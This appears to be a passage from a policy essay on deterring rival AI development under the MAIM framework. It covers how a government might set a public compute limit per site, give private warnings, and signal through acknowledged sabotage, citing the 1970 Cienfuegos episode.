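A government might announce something like this, with 100,000 chips as a placeholder:

"No single site may hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, counted at peak 16-bit speed. We will not attack sites that stay below this limit and whose operators answer our questions. If a site exceeds it, we will demand an explanation within 14 days. Unless we receive a satisfactory one, we will respond by means of our own choosing."

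A red line has to define the prohibited act exactly, including the unit, the counting rule and what counts as a single site. Hendrycks and Khoja's "intelligence recursion" is too vague to do this. The target state also needs an equally exact assurance that it will not be punished if it complies, which Iran seems to have lacked.

The statement commits the government only to demanding an explanation, which it can do even if its evidence is uncertain. It can then fit its response to the size of the breach. The government also has a practical reason not to describe a cyberattack in advance, since the rival could then find and fix the weakness the attack relied on.

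Warnings about a particular site are better given privately. In 1970 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba. Crall and Martin (2012), in *Cool Hand Nuke*, argue that the dispute was potentially more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, yet Washington never framed it as a crisis and kept it from the public. The Soviet Union backed down, as it had in 1962. A government that receives a quiet warning can cancel construction without seeming to surrender. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could carry such warnings, along with evidence too sensitive to publish. The limit itself should still be public, so that allies know about it before anyone enforces it.

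In private, the deterring state could also rule out some responses, for example by promising that a first cyberattack would affect only the suspect site. It should not reveal how large a margin it allows for measurement error, because the rival could treat the top of that margin as the real limit.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the rival has to learn from the first response what it did wrong and how to put it right. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of failure is enough to discourage a project. That may be true of sabotage meant only to delay, but if it is meant as a warning, the rival has to know who is behind it. Otherwise, an operator whose chips began to fail more often might just order replacements. A government that wants to give a warning must admit to the sabotage, at least privately, and say which site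 and limit it concerns, what the rival must do to end the pressure, and by when.

The deterring state should agree on its demand with its allies before any breach, so that it doesn't improvise as Obama did in 2013. The rival is most likely to fear retaliation in the first days after a breach, and the deterring state can then offer to hold back if the rival shuts down the extra chips or lets inspectors in. The offer loses much of its value once the site has finished training a model.
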